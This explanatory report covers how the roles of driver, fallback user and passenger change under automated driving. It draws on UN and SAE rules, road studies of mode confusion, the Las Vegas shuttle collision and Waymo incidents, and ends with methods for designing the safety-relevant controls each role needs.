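# Showing users the controls they still need when a car takes over the driving

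## What changes for the person in the seat when an automated driving feature switches on?

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do all of the driving of a vehicle for a sustained period, at least under certain conditions. Once it takes over, the person in the driver's seat may be free to look away from the road and answer email, provided they can take the wheel again on request, or they may have no part in the driving at all. The controls they need change too. They are no longer using the accelerator and might press it by accident with a knee. The button that ends automated driving, which had no use while they were driving, becomes one of the most important controls within reach.

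### The driving task and who performs it

Engineers call the real-time work of driving the dynamic driving task. It covers watching the road, deciding on manoeuvres, steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* includes signalling among the tasks that an automated driving system (ADS) handles. Choosing a destination is not part of the dynamic driving task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

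An automated driving feature is an application of an ADS for stated conditions, such as motorway traffic jams. Those conditions, which include road type, speed and weather, make up the feature's operational design domain. Features differ mainly in whether the system or a person has to respond when the car is about to leave that domain.

With driver assistance, a human driver supervises throughout and remains responsible, though it can look much the same as automated driving from the driver's seat because the car steers, brakes and accelerates. The UN has separate rules for these driver control assistance systems (DCAS). Under the text published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage from driving, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain without further human input.

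People usually describe these differences using J3016, a six-level scale published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE released a new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), on 20 September 2026. The table shows shortened versions of its descriptors beside the older level names, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists.

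| Level | Older name | What the feature does (2026 descriptor, shortened) | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No driving automation | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Supports steering or speed under continual supervision | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supports steering and speed under continual supervision | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction | Fallback user |
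| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under defined conditions; needs no human driving to mitigate risk | Passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions in which humans can drive | Passenger |

The older names, "partial", "conditional" and "high", ranked the machine and gave a buyer little idea of what to do in the seat. In each new descriptor, SAE states what the person still has to do. SAE cautions that the descriptors are not the definitions, which take up much of the document. Its summary of the new edition announces no change to the user roles, and the Level 3 descriptor describes the same duty as before.

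Autonomous Vehicle International reported at the time that the 2021 edition added two roles for people outside the vehicle, the remote assistant and the remote driver, and clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 feature may carry out some of the fallback by itself, and a Level 4 feature may alert the people on board, so a person can't tell from an alert alone whether they have to drive.

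SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on the next. It defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they are actually doing. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

### Driver, fallback user and passenger

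The main legal text on automated driving is now a UN framework that regulators approved in June 2026. Its terms are similar to SAE's but not identical, and *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares the terms across countries, sets out the differences. In the UN texts, an "ADS user" is always human. A driver is a user who performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. Because "part" is enough, a person who supervises an assistance feature is still a driver. A fallback user sits inside the vehicle and is responsible for taking over the driving after the system has started its fallback response. A passenger is anyone who is neither a driver nor a fallback user.

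SAE's counterpart is the "fallback-ready user", someone qualified and able to operate the vehicle who stays receptive to the system's alerts and to evident failures. SAE allows this user to be outside the vehicle, driving by remote link if necessary, while the UN definition requires an occupant. SAE's user must also respond to a failure that anyone on board would notice, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. Under the UN definition, the duty to respond depends on the system acting first. A person who has to react unprompted needs a usable steering wheel and brake at all times, not only after a warning.

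Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, because an authorised feature is driving. With some exceptions, that person is not criminally liable for how the car drives. The authorised self-driving entity, the body named in the authorisation as responsible for the car's behaviour, faces sanctions instead. The government has not yet brought the full authorisation scheme into force. In practice, the user-in-charge of a car with a traffic-jam feature would be the same person as the UN's fallback user, but the British term concerns who is liable for the driving, while the UN term sets out what the person must be able to do.

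Other countries still use the word "driver" for someone who is not driving. Swiss law uses it for a person who has activated an approved motorway pilot and need not monitor the road continuously. Germany keeps *Fahrzeugführer* (vehicle driver). US vehicle safety standards generally define the driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control, while Texas and Florida treat the ADS as the operator once it is on. The word "driver" in a manual or dashboard message will therefore mean different things in different markets. Here it means only a person who is driving or supervising assistance.

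### Features that need a person and features that do not

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the UN framework divides automated driving features into ADSF-1, which relies on a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which does not. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5.

An ADSF-2 vehicle can have a steering wheel and people on board, but the feature has no fallback response that needs one of those people. SAE made this point in an April 2026 proposal to the UN expert group, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. SAE was objecting to draft guidance under which the two types of feature could meet different standards when they stop the car. It argued that both must aim for a safe place to stop, in line with the traffic rules, once the vehicle has left its operational design domain.

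The types of feature differ in how they can respond to a police officer directing traffic by hand. Draft UN guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would let an ADSF-1 feature deal with the officer's instructions by passing control to the fallback user. Manufacturers may also rely on means outside the ADS, such as remote intervention or letting the officer drive. The person in the seat of a car with an ADSF-1 feature is therefore part of the safety design. If they are asleep or have the seat folded flat, the system has one fewer way to handle the situation.

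### One commute, four changes of role

For example, a commuter's route to work might include twenty kilometres of motorway that is congested on most mornings. The commuter's car has an ADSF-1 traffic-jam feature that works on motorways in dense traffic, below 60 km/h and in dry weather. It also has an ordinary assistance feature for faster traffic. The commuter's role can change in four ways during a single trip.

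The commuter drives until the car reaches the back of the traffic jam. The display then shows that the traffic-jam feature is available, the commuter presses a button, and the automated driving system (ADS) takes over. The commuter no longer has to watch the road, judge gaps, steer, brake or signal, but must stay able to drive, a lighter duty that is easier to forget. In the UN framework, this includes sitting correctly, so the commuter can't move to the back seat or recline to sleep. Some obligations, such as wearing a seat belt, stay the same.

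**Automated to manual.** When the jam thins out beyond a junction, the car issues a takeover request, the signal for the fallback user to resume driving. (UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, calls it a transition demand.) The commuter looks up, takes hold of the wheel and drives. Under the UN rules, the fallback user must be in contact with the steering control before the system finishes deactivating, so someone or something should always be driving. Every driving duty returns to the commuter at once, including minor ones such as using the wipers if it has begun to drizzle. The whole process is called a handback, and how long it takes depends partly on what the display shows. The commuter can also end automated driving without a request, which is called an intervention, perhaps because they want to leave at the next exit or dislike how the car is behaving.

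**Automated to assisted.** The car may instead switch from the traffic-jam feature to the assistance feature. The commuter is again fully responsible for watching the road and correcting the car, just as after a change to manual driving. But the commuter feels very little difference, because the steering wheel still turns by itself and the car still keeps its distance from the one in front. This looks like the easiest of the four changes to miss, since after a change to manual driving a person who does nothing soon notices that the car is not steering. The UN expert group on ADS still has transitions from automated driving to DCAS on its agenda for discussion at its 7–11 December 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

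**Automated to stopped.** If the commuter has dozed off and does not respond to the takeover request, the ADS has to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, a stable stop. China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, has a similar requirement, which it calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. The ADS is still driving while the car slows down. The harder part for the commuter comes after the stop, when they wake up, perhaps on the hard shoulder or in a traffic lane, and have to decide whether to drive on, call for help, stay belted or get out. A passenger in an ADSF-2 vehicle may face the same situation without a steering wheel or a driving licence, and then the only useful controls are those for doors, communication and help.

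### Five groups of safety-relevant controls

A safety-relevant control is any control whose use, misuse or absence can change the risk to occupants or other road users. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a pedal that someone presses by mistake and a stop button that a designer left out, but it usually excludes the radio volume. Safety-relevant controls fall into five groups.

| Group | Typical controls | In the commuter's car during the jam |
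|---|---|---|
| Motion | Steering wheel, brake, accelerator, gear selector, parking brake | Not needed for now, but needed within seconds of a takeover request |
| Automation | Buttons that start or end automated driving, settings for the feature | The commuter's way into and out of the fallback role |
| Visibility and signalling | Wipers, demister, headlamps, indicators, horn, hazard lights | Partly the system's job, and the commuter's again at handback |
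| Occupant protection | Seat belts, seat adjustment, door locks, windows | In use throughout, whoever is driving |
| Help or stop requests | Emergency call, request to pull over, contact with a remote operator | Rarely used, and urgent when they are |

The groups overlap. A brake pedal is a motion control, but it is also an automation control in a car where pressing it ends automated driving. Hazard lights signal to other traffic and can also call for help. Seat adjustment is the least obvious entry because in a conventional car it mainly affects comfort and reach. But a fallback user has to be correctly seated, so a motor that reclines the seat can leave them unable to take over when the feature depends on them.

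Designers also can't assume that every vehicle will have every group of controls. Alongside the new framework, the UN forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations, according to UN News, so that they still apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without traditional driver controls. Such a vehicle may not have the motion group, which makes the controls for help and stopping more important.

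### What the UN adopted, and when it takes effect

The framework comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 June 2026. Countries held two votes that day on matching requirements, because the rules fall under two treaties with different members. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimously in favour. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement.

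UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, provides for approval of the vehicle before sale, and other parties that apply the regulation recognise that approval. Based on the categories in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the version under the 1998 agreement, is not directly binding. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, calls such regulations non-binding templates. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party should start its own process for bringing the text into national law and notify the forum in writing if it finds that it cannot.

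No. 185 is still a draft in treaty law, although reports of the June vote described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same date, about 30 January 2027. With 62 parties, blocking it would take thirteen objections, which seems very unlikely after a unanimous vote. UN News gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but the depositary notice takes precedence.

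Parts of the text may change soon, as a follow-up mandate recorded by GlobalAutoRegs provides for at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029. The rules also give manufacturers considerable flexibility. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the expert group, explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its users will find the right control, and cannot just fit a prescribed one.

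### Cars on sale at the end of 2026

Despite this legal activity, few cars put a private owner in the fallback role. Honda leased a small batch in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, first in Germany and then in parts of the United States, and BMW followed with a similar option in the 7 Series. Both German makers dropped the feature when they revised their flagship models in 2026. It is not clear that a private buyer in Europe or North America can order any new car with such a feature this December.

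Mercedes-Benz is launching an assistance system instead. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that MB.Drive Assist Pro, which helps with the driving from one address to another, reaches selected Californian cities in December 2026 through an early access programme. Its user remains the driver for the whole trip. People who ride in driverless taxis are passengers, and these taxis are becoming more common. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the year before.

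Cars that give the person in the seat the fallback role may go on sale again. China's GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The secretary of the UN working party behind the new rules told the news agency AFP that a few manufacturers were already "in the starting blocks".

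## What goes wrong when users misread their role or cannot reach a control?

So few fallback users are on the road that the role has almost no crash record. The evidence comes from test drives, surveys of people whose cars have driver assistance, and incidents in driverless shuttles and taxis. It covers several problems, and a clearer display might fix one but not another.

### Four kinds of failure

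Mode confusion occurs when a user believes that the wrong mode is active. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes an example from a road study of the Tesla Model S by Wilson and colleagues. A 51-year-old participant thought the car was steering itself until he noticed that he was having to steer. He had not noticed until then that the large blue symbol for the assistance system was missing from the dashboard.

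A user may know the mode but pick the wrong control. In one of TNO's test drives, a BMW issued a takeover request and the driver pressed the accelerator. The car did not respond, because he had to grip the steering wheel first.

The right control may also be out of reach, or somewhere the user can't find it. In Las Vegas in 2017, the attendant on a driverless shuttle was trying to get the attention of a truck driver who was reversing towards it. The horn button was on a hand-held controller inside a closed compartment, according to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

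A user may also operate a control by accident. The researcher Mica Endsley kept a record of six months with a Tesla Model S, in which the lever for cruise control and automatic steering sat directly below the indicator lever. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that on several occasions the car sped up when the driver meant to change lanes.

One failure can lead to another. The TNO report describes an invented case in which a driver wants to switch on hands-off assistance on a motorway but presses the neighbouring button by mistake. The display gives no visible feedback, the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. The slip has led to mode confusion by the time the driver lets go. An investigator who recorded only the mode confusion would miss that the two buttons were too close together.

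### How drivers lose track of the mode

The Dutch road safety institute SWOV studied mode confusion for the same ministry that commissioned the TNO work. *Who is driving?* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025) defines it as uncertainty and misconceptions about who has what control over the driving task at a given moment. The paper distinguishes general mode confusion, in which a person does not understand how the system works or what they are supposed to do, from transient mode confusion, in which a person does not know whether a system is on. A better status symbol could help with transient mode confusion, but it would do little for someone who misunderstands what the symbol means.

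SWOV also tried a way to measure the problem. The researchers read the manuals and owners' forums for two cars on the market, identified likely causes of confusion, and built mock-ups of them in a virtual-reality driving simulator. They paused the drive at chosen moments and asked participants which mode they thought was active. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call the results promising for the method but warn that stopping a drive to ask questions can change how people behave.

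The most detailed recent road study is Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson's *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025). Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. They could drive manually, use a Level 2 assistance system, or hand over to what looked like a Level 3 feature but was actually a second driver hidden in the back seat, known as a Wizard of Oz set-up. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes and saw one display on the way out and a different one on the way back.

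| What the drivers did | Times observed | Number of drivers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 assistance without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

(For attempts to start Level 3, the paper gives four drivers in one place and 15 in another.)

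Of the two errors in the rows about hands, letting go of the wheel at Level 2 is the dangerous one, because the driver may no longer be supervising a car that needs supervision. A driver who holds the wheel unnecessarily at Level 3 only loses some comfort. Letting go does not prove mode confusion, though. In two of the 11 cases the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test what the car would do, and Kim and colleagues accept that other drivers may not have taken in the instructions. Researchers often infer what drivers understand from what they do. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025), of the German federal road research institute, question how sound such tests are.

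The drivers who switched off assistance did so by braking or holding down the accelerator. They noticed some time later that it was off and could not work out why. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one of them said. Some may have pressed the pedal on purpose without knowing that this would end assistance.

After a takeover request, two of the three drivers were confused because they had been using Level 2 before they switched to Level 3 and expected the car to return to it. It went to manual driving instead. The BMW that TNO tested also went to manual driving when the testers left Level 3, even though they had entered it from Level 2. An earlier survey by Kim and others had found that drivers would rather go straight from Level 3 to manual driving, so a designer can't satisfy everyone. Whichever rule the designer picks, the car has to follow it every time and show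 the driver which level it has switched to.

All three drivers were confused only at their first takeover request, which suggests that people learn this quickly. Participants had little time to learn, since the route allowed only about eight minutes of Level 3 driving in each direction. For safety reasons, the researchers had also told them not to use the brake or the steering wheel at Level 3, so the study provides no evidence about what people do with those controls when an automated car alarms them.

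A better display may not prevent most of these errors. Both displays in the Gothenburg car had problems. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding* (2025) reports an online study in which 1,080 people looked at 45 displays for Level 2 cars, and the design had only a limited effect on whether they understood who was controlling what. Pictures on a screen lack the movement of a real car, but participants in Wilson's Tesla study also tended to discover their mistakes from the car's behaviour or from a researcher rather than from the display.

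### What TNO found in a BMW

The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether vehicle approval should cover the interaction between car and driver, and asked whether an existing engineering method could be used for this. The method, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), comes from the standard ISO 21448 and deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't pick out an obstacle in fog. Van der Ploeg and colleagues treated a misleading display or an unexpected response to a control as the same kind of hazard.

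They first used the owner's manual to diagram every mode and every change between modes, then diagrammed each exchange between driver and car during a change. At each step they asked what would happen if the driver missed the car's signal, noticed it without taking it in, or misunderstood it. They asked the same about the driver's signals to the car. After a trial on paper with a Mercedes-Benz EQS, they applied the method to a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. The BMW had eight modes, from no assistance to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 feature for motorway queues below 60 km/h.

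The test matrix had 38 rows. Most listed a starting mode, an action and the mode or response to check, with space for the time and comments. Some rows were for checking which mode the car returned to after Level 3, what the accelerator did, or what happened if the driver changed position. The testers found that the driver could not adjust the seat while Personal Pilot was on, and that unfastening the seat belt switched the feature off.

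The manual misled the testers about how to start BMW's hands-off assistance. The driver had to let go of the wheel once the display showed that the mode was ready. BMW states that the assistance is "automatically offered" when conditions allow, and the testers took this to mean that the car would switch to it without any action from the driver. The on-screen message mentioned only a comfortable hand position near the wheel, and the testers spent some time wondering why the mode would not come on. The green lights on the steering wheel that should have marked the assisted modes also stayed dark, although the team had enabled them in the settings.

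In the most telling incident, which took a few seconds, a driver switched on Personal Pilot in slow traffic and the cars ahead began to pull away almost at once. The feature works only in a queue, so the car issued a takeover request, without the advance warning it gives when there is time. The driver saw the gap growing and pushed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not accelerate because his hands were touching the wheel too lightly for it to register a grip. "Now we are a hazard on the road," he remarked. He then gripped the wheel firmly and drove off.

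Van der Ploeg and colleagues class this as mode confusion because the driver misjudged how the system would behave. He knew that the car had been driving and was prompting him to take over, but not that the accelerator would work only once he was holding the wheel. A larger mode symbol would not have helped him, but a prompt to grip the wheel might have, and the TNO team suggests an audible one. The car's response followed UN Regulation No. 157, which lets the accelerator end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel, presumably to prevent an accidental press from ending it.

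Other rows of the matrix help explain the mistake. In the BMW's ordinary assistance modes, pressing the accelerator overrode the system with no extra condition. A driver could use the pedal that way for weeks and then find that it did nothing when pressing it felt urgent. Other testers handled the same takeover request without trouble when traffic gave them no reason to accelerate or brake, because they naturally took the wheel.

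On another drive, at about 25 km/h, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed a message, without a countdown, that Personal Pilot was ending soon. The driver took the message for an early reminder and was surprised when the alarm followed, but he was watching the road and took over promptly. The authors worry about a driver who is looking at a phone then. They also note that drivers cannot see many of the reasons for a takeover request. BMW's manual lists more than thirty conditions for using Personal Pilot, including a dry road, enough washer fluid for the sensors and a driver who is not wearing gloves.

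TNO's work is better suited to finding faults than to measuring how common they are. The drivers were testers who knew what to look for, and the report describes no sample of ordinary drivers and gives no results from a mode confusion questionnaire. It also does not estimate how likely any of these misunderstandings is to lead to a crash. TNO doubts that its matrix covered every combination of circumstances that matters, because the accelerator incident depended on traffic happening to speed up seconds after the feature came on. The rule behind that incident still applies to other cars approved under Regulation No. 157.

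### Owners who do not know what their car has

The TNO analysis assumed that users had read the manual thoroughly, which its authors doubt is realistic. Many owners do not even know which assistance features their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. According to a catalogue of factory equipment, all of these cars had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1 per cent of respondents believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent believed it had no lane-keeping assistance.

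Many of those who were wrong had never used the feature or had received no information about it. Those who were right and confident tended to have used it, to have had clear feedback from the car, or to have had an explanation from the dealer. The researchers did not inspect any cars, so a few of the mismatches may be errors in the catalogue. Drivers who never switch on lane keeping are also not at risk of trusting it too much. But if almost three in ten owners can overlook a whole steering system, it would be rash to assume that owners know about a stop button they have never needed.

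Experience with one make can also mislead a driver in another. Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025), who surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems, report that lane centring in Ford and Nissan cars at the time stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while in Tesla and General Motors cars it did not. A driver used to a Ford could therefore make a small steering correction in a Tesla and wrongly expect lane centring to stay on.

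### Eleven seconds in Las Vegas

The shuttle in the Las Vegas collision was a Navya Arma, a small electric bus with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. On 8 November 2017, its first day carrying the public, it had seven passengers and an attendant on board. The attendant was there to supervise and to step in if necessary. He had two emergency stop buttons on the wall, an intercom to the manufacturer's control centre in France, and the hand-held controller, with which he could steer the shuttle, sound the horn and work the doors and indicators.

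A truck was reversing into an alley ahead. The shuttle's sensors detected it at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres, as programmed. When the shuttle was about three metres from the truck and had almost stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming. The attendant and the passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit the shuttle, causing minor damage and no injuries.

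The control within the attendant's reach could only do what the shuttle was already doing. He needed to back up or make a noise, but the controller for both was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had thought of switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis, which ran the shuttle, confirmed that this was its policy. Yet in its application to import the vehicle, Keolis had told the US road safety regulator that trained staff would be in a position to take control if needed.

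The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's decision to reverse into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. The one contributing factor it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. It also found that without easy access to the controller, the attendant was less able to attract the driver's attention, for example with the horn. The Board did not estimate how long it would have taken to fetch the controller, switch to manual mode and move the shuttle, so eleven seconds may or may not have been enough. If the attendant had already been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn with one press. Keolis afterwards told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

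### A passenger going round a car park

A robotaxi passenger has fewer controls than the attendant had. In December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, was riding to the airport in Phoenix in a driverless car run by Waymo when it began to circle a car park. ABC Action News' *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles* reports that he counted eight circles. Waymo noticed the problem, and an employee called him through the car's speakers. The employee said that staff could not control the car themselves and asked him to use the app, then said that they were trying to pull the car over. The screens showed that the car was pausing the ride and looking for a place to stop. Waymo said the delay was five minutes, and Johns caught his flight.

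Waymo's support site tells passengers that they can end a ride early by tapping a "Pull over" button in the app or on the passenger screen. Kowatek's *I’m getting dizzy*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes Johns's spokesperson as saying that Johns "was not immediately aware" of the button and had no chance to use it before the employee came on the line. Johns was also unsure of his role. He told ABC13 in January 2025 that he had wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car got to a tenth loop.

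The Autopian's *Man Claims To Have Been Trapped In A Circling Waymo* argued that the button would have done exactly what Johns wanted, that the remote operator stopped the car, and that he was never really trapped. This is a fair correction to some of the headlines, but it assumes that the button would have worked. Pressing the button makes the car look for a safe place to stop, and this car was having trouble finding its way out of a car park. Even a working stop button doesn't protect a worried passenger who doesn't know about it. The employee's first suggestion also depended on Johns finding the right thing to tap on his phone.

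404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes a different problem. Two men stood in front of a passenger's car in San Francisco and asked for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. She needed a way to get moving or to summon help, and a button for pulling over is useless when the car is already stopped. She had not overlooked a control, and designers who look only for overlooked controls will not find cases like hers, in which the useful control may not exist.

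### Which findings apply to automated driving

None of these incidents comes with a count of the times when nothing went wrong. The Las Vegas shuttle carried 32,827 riders over the year of its trial, but nobody recorded how often an attendant needed the controller and could not reach it. In the Gothenburg study, three of the 16 drivers (19 per cent) were confused, but with so few people the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 per cent. Cars that put their owners in the fallback role have covered too little distance to give a better figure.

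The findings about reach and placement carry over most easily to cars with an ADS, because they depend on the physical layout of the controls and not on who is driving. Two levers that drivers mix up in a car with assistance will be just as easy to mix up in a car with an ADS. The attendant in Las Vegas had trained for weeks, but the controller was still out of reach.

Mode confusion from driver assistance partly carries over to automated driving. A car with an automated driving feature will usually have driver assistance too, so its owner can still make the old mistakes as well as new ones. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which people who alternated between partial and conditional automation made more mode errors than people who had only partial automation. This is a reason to expect more confusion in cars with both features than the Tesla studies found,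 at least at first.

Crash investigations need more careful interpretation because most of them concern driver assistance. Mohammad and colleagues cite the US regulator for a link between mode confusion and fatal crashes. Looking away from the road is a failure when a driver is using assistance, but it is normal when an ADS is driving. The mistaken belief that the car is still in charge is a risk with both systems. It could be just as deadly in the seconds after a handback, when a person who has been reading takes the wheel and assumes that some assistance is still on.

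Robotaxi passengers never have to drive, so incidents involving them can't show how handbacks go wrong. They are more useful for understanding the problems of first-time users. A car's owner may be confused by the first takeover request and understand the second, as the drivers in Gothenburg seem to have done, but a robotaxi carries new passengers all day. Johns told Fortune that he had taken only one Waymo before, a "very short ride" (*A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, 2025). A passenger on such a ride has little reason to look for the button that ends it.

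## Which controls does each role still need?

Designers have to start from the tasks that somebody must do during a trip, because a list of a car's existing controls cannot show which ones are missing. For example, the woman in the blocked San Francisco robotaxi may have lacked a useful control.

### From tasks to controls

The work takes five steps:

1. List every task in the trip, including those before the car sets off and after it stops.
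2. For each role, assign each task to the system, the user or somebody else, such as a remote operator.
3. For each task that the user keeps, find the control that does it and the information the user needs to operate it.
4. Work out how soon the user may need the control: at once, before a handback, or only after the car has stopped.
5. Ask what harm could follow if the control is missing, out of reach or pressed by mistake.

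In *Possible roles for humans driving in automated vehicles*, a presentation from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, Brouwer gives two rules for assigning driving tasks. A human must do every part that the automation does not do, and compensate for every part that it does imperfectly. The presentation splits motorway driving into keeping lane and following other cars, changing lanes, overtaking, merging, exiting, passing roadworks and dealing with emergency vehicles. A feature that keeps its lane and overtakes still leaves the person to merge and exit, which requires the steering wheel, pedals, indicators and mirrors.

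Designers may forget the rule about imperfect automation once they have marked a task as automated. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that can drive without human supervision, requires the system to sound the horn where appropriate. It also defines an on-board operator, whose role is roughly that of the Las Vegas attendant. This person may start or stop the automated driving system (ADS), ask it to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, change the route and help passengers. The definition does not mention the horn, though a manufacturer could still provide one. If the system fails to recognise that a reversing truck will not stop, the operator may again have no quick way to warn the truck's driver.

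The last two steps can conflict. For example, the accelerator has to stay within a fallback user's reach, so the designer must also decide what an accidental press should do.

### What hazard analysis adds

Under ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each dangerous event for the injuries it could cause, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and whether the people involved could avoid that harm. Together, these ratings determine how rigorous the development has to be. The standard calls the third rating controllability. An event counts as simple to control if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and as difficult to control if fewer than 90 per cent could.

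That rating depends on the role. If the wiper motor fails in heavy rain, a driver notices at once and slows down. A fallback user who is reading may not notice until the car issues a takeover request, when they look up and cannot see through the windscreen. An engineer who gave the fallback user the driver's rating would understate the risk. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Monkhouse (2022) argues that controllability needs re-examining once people and machines share the driving.

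ISO 26262 starts from a malfunction, but the accelerator in TNO's BMW incident worked as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can deal with such cases. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each of them gets. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were not given, given when it would do harm, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Then they look for what could cause the harmful cases.

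Monkhouse's thesis combines STPA with the assignment of tasks. It lists driving competencies, from strategic choices down to control of the car, including those needed before and after driving. It compares what the driver and the system are each responsible for, then analyses the commands that pass between them. For an automated lane-keeping system, it examines the transfer of control as well as the car's path and speed. Monkhouse did most of the case studies alone, but engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica took part in one. The thesis describes the method as a proof of concept, which still needs testing to see whether engineers could use it on a real product.

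ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, covers the development of Level 3 and Level 4 features, from defining them to monitoring them on the road. It includes assumptions and requirements that fall outside the automated driving system. One such assumption would be that the fallback user will clear the windscreen, and engineers can test it once it is written down.

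The draft treats driver, passenger and fallback-ready user as roles that a person can hold one at a time, in any order, during a trip. In its example, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger while a Level 4 motorway feature is on and becomes the driver again when the car has to leave the motorway. A designer who considered only the passenger's needs during automated driving could leave that person badly prepared to take over driving at the exit.

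### Tasks outside the dynamic driving task

The European Commission's definition of the dynamic driving task does not mention demisting the glass, closing the doors or checking that people are wearing their seat belts. A system could therefore do the whole task and leave all of these undone. This hardly matters in a conventional car, because the driver takes care of these jobs without anyone having to assign them.

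In 2025, the UN's World Forum made the driver's tasks outside the dynamic driving task (DDT) one of three topics cutting across its existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). The working groups then drew up a series of lists. GlobalAutoRegs catalogues a French list from February of the tasks "performed by an ADS" (automated driving system), followed by European Commission papers in March and April that set out high-level requirements. The consolidated list, catalogued as GlobalAutoRegs' *Non-DDT requirements for ADS* (2025), is dated 9 May, and the associations of car makers and parts suppliers commented on it five days later. The change from "tasks" to "requirements" matters because the manufacturer is responsible for meeting a requirement for the ADS, whereas a task can fall to anyone.

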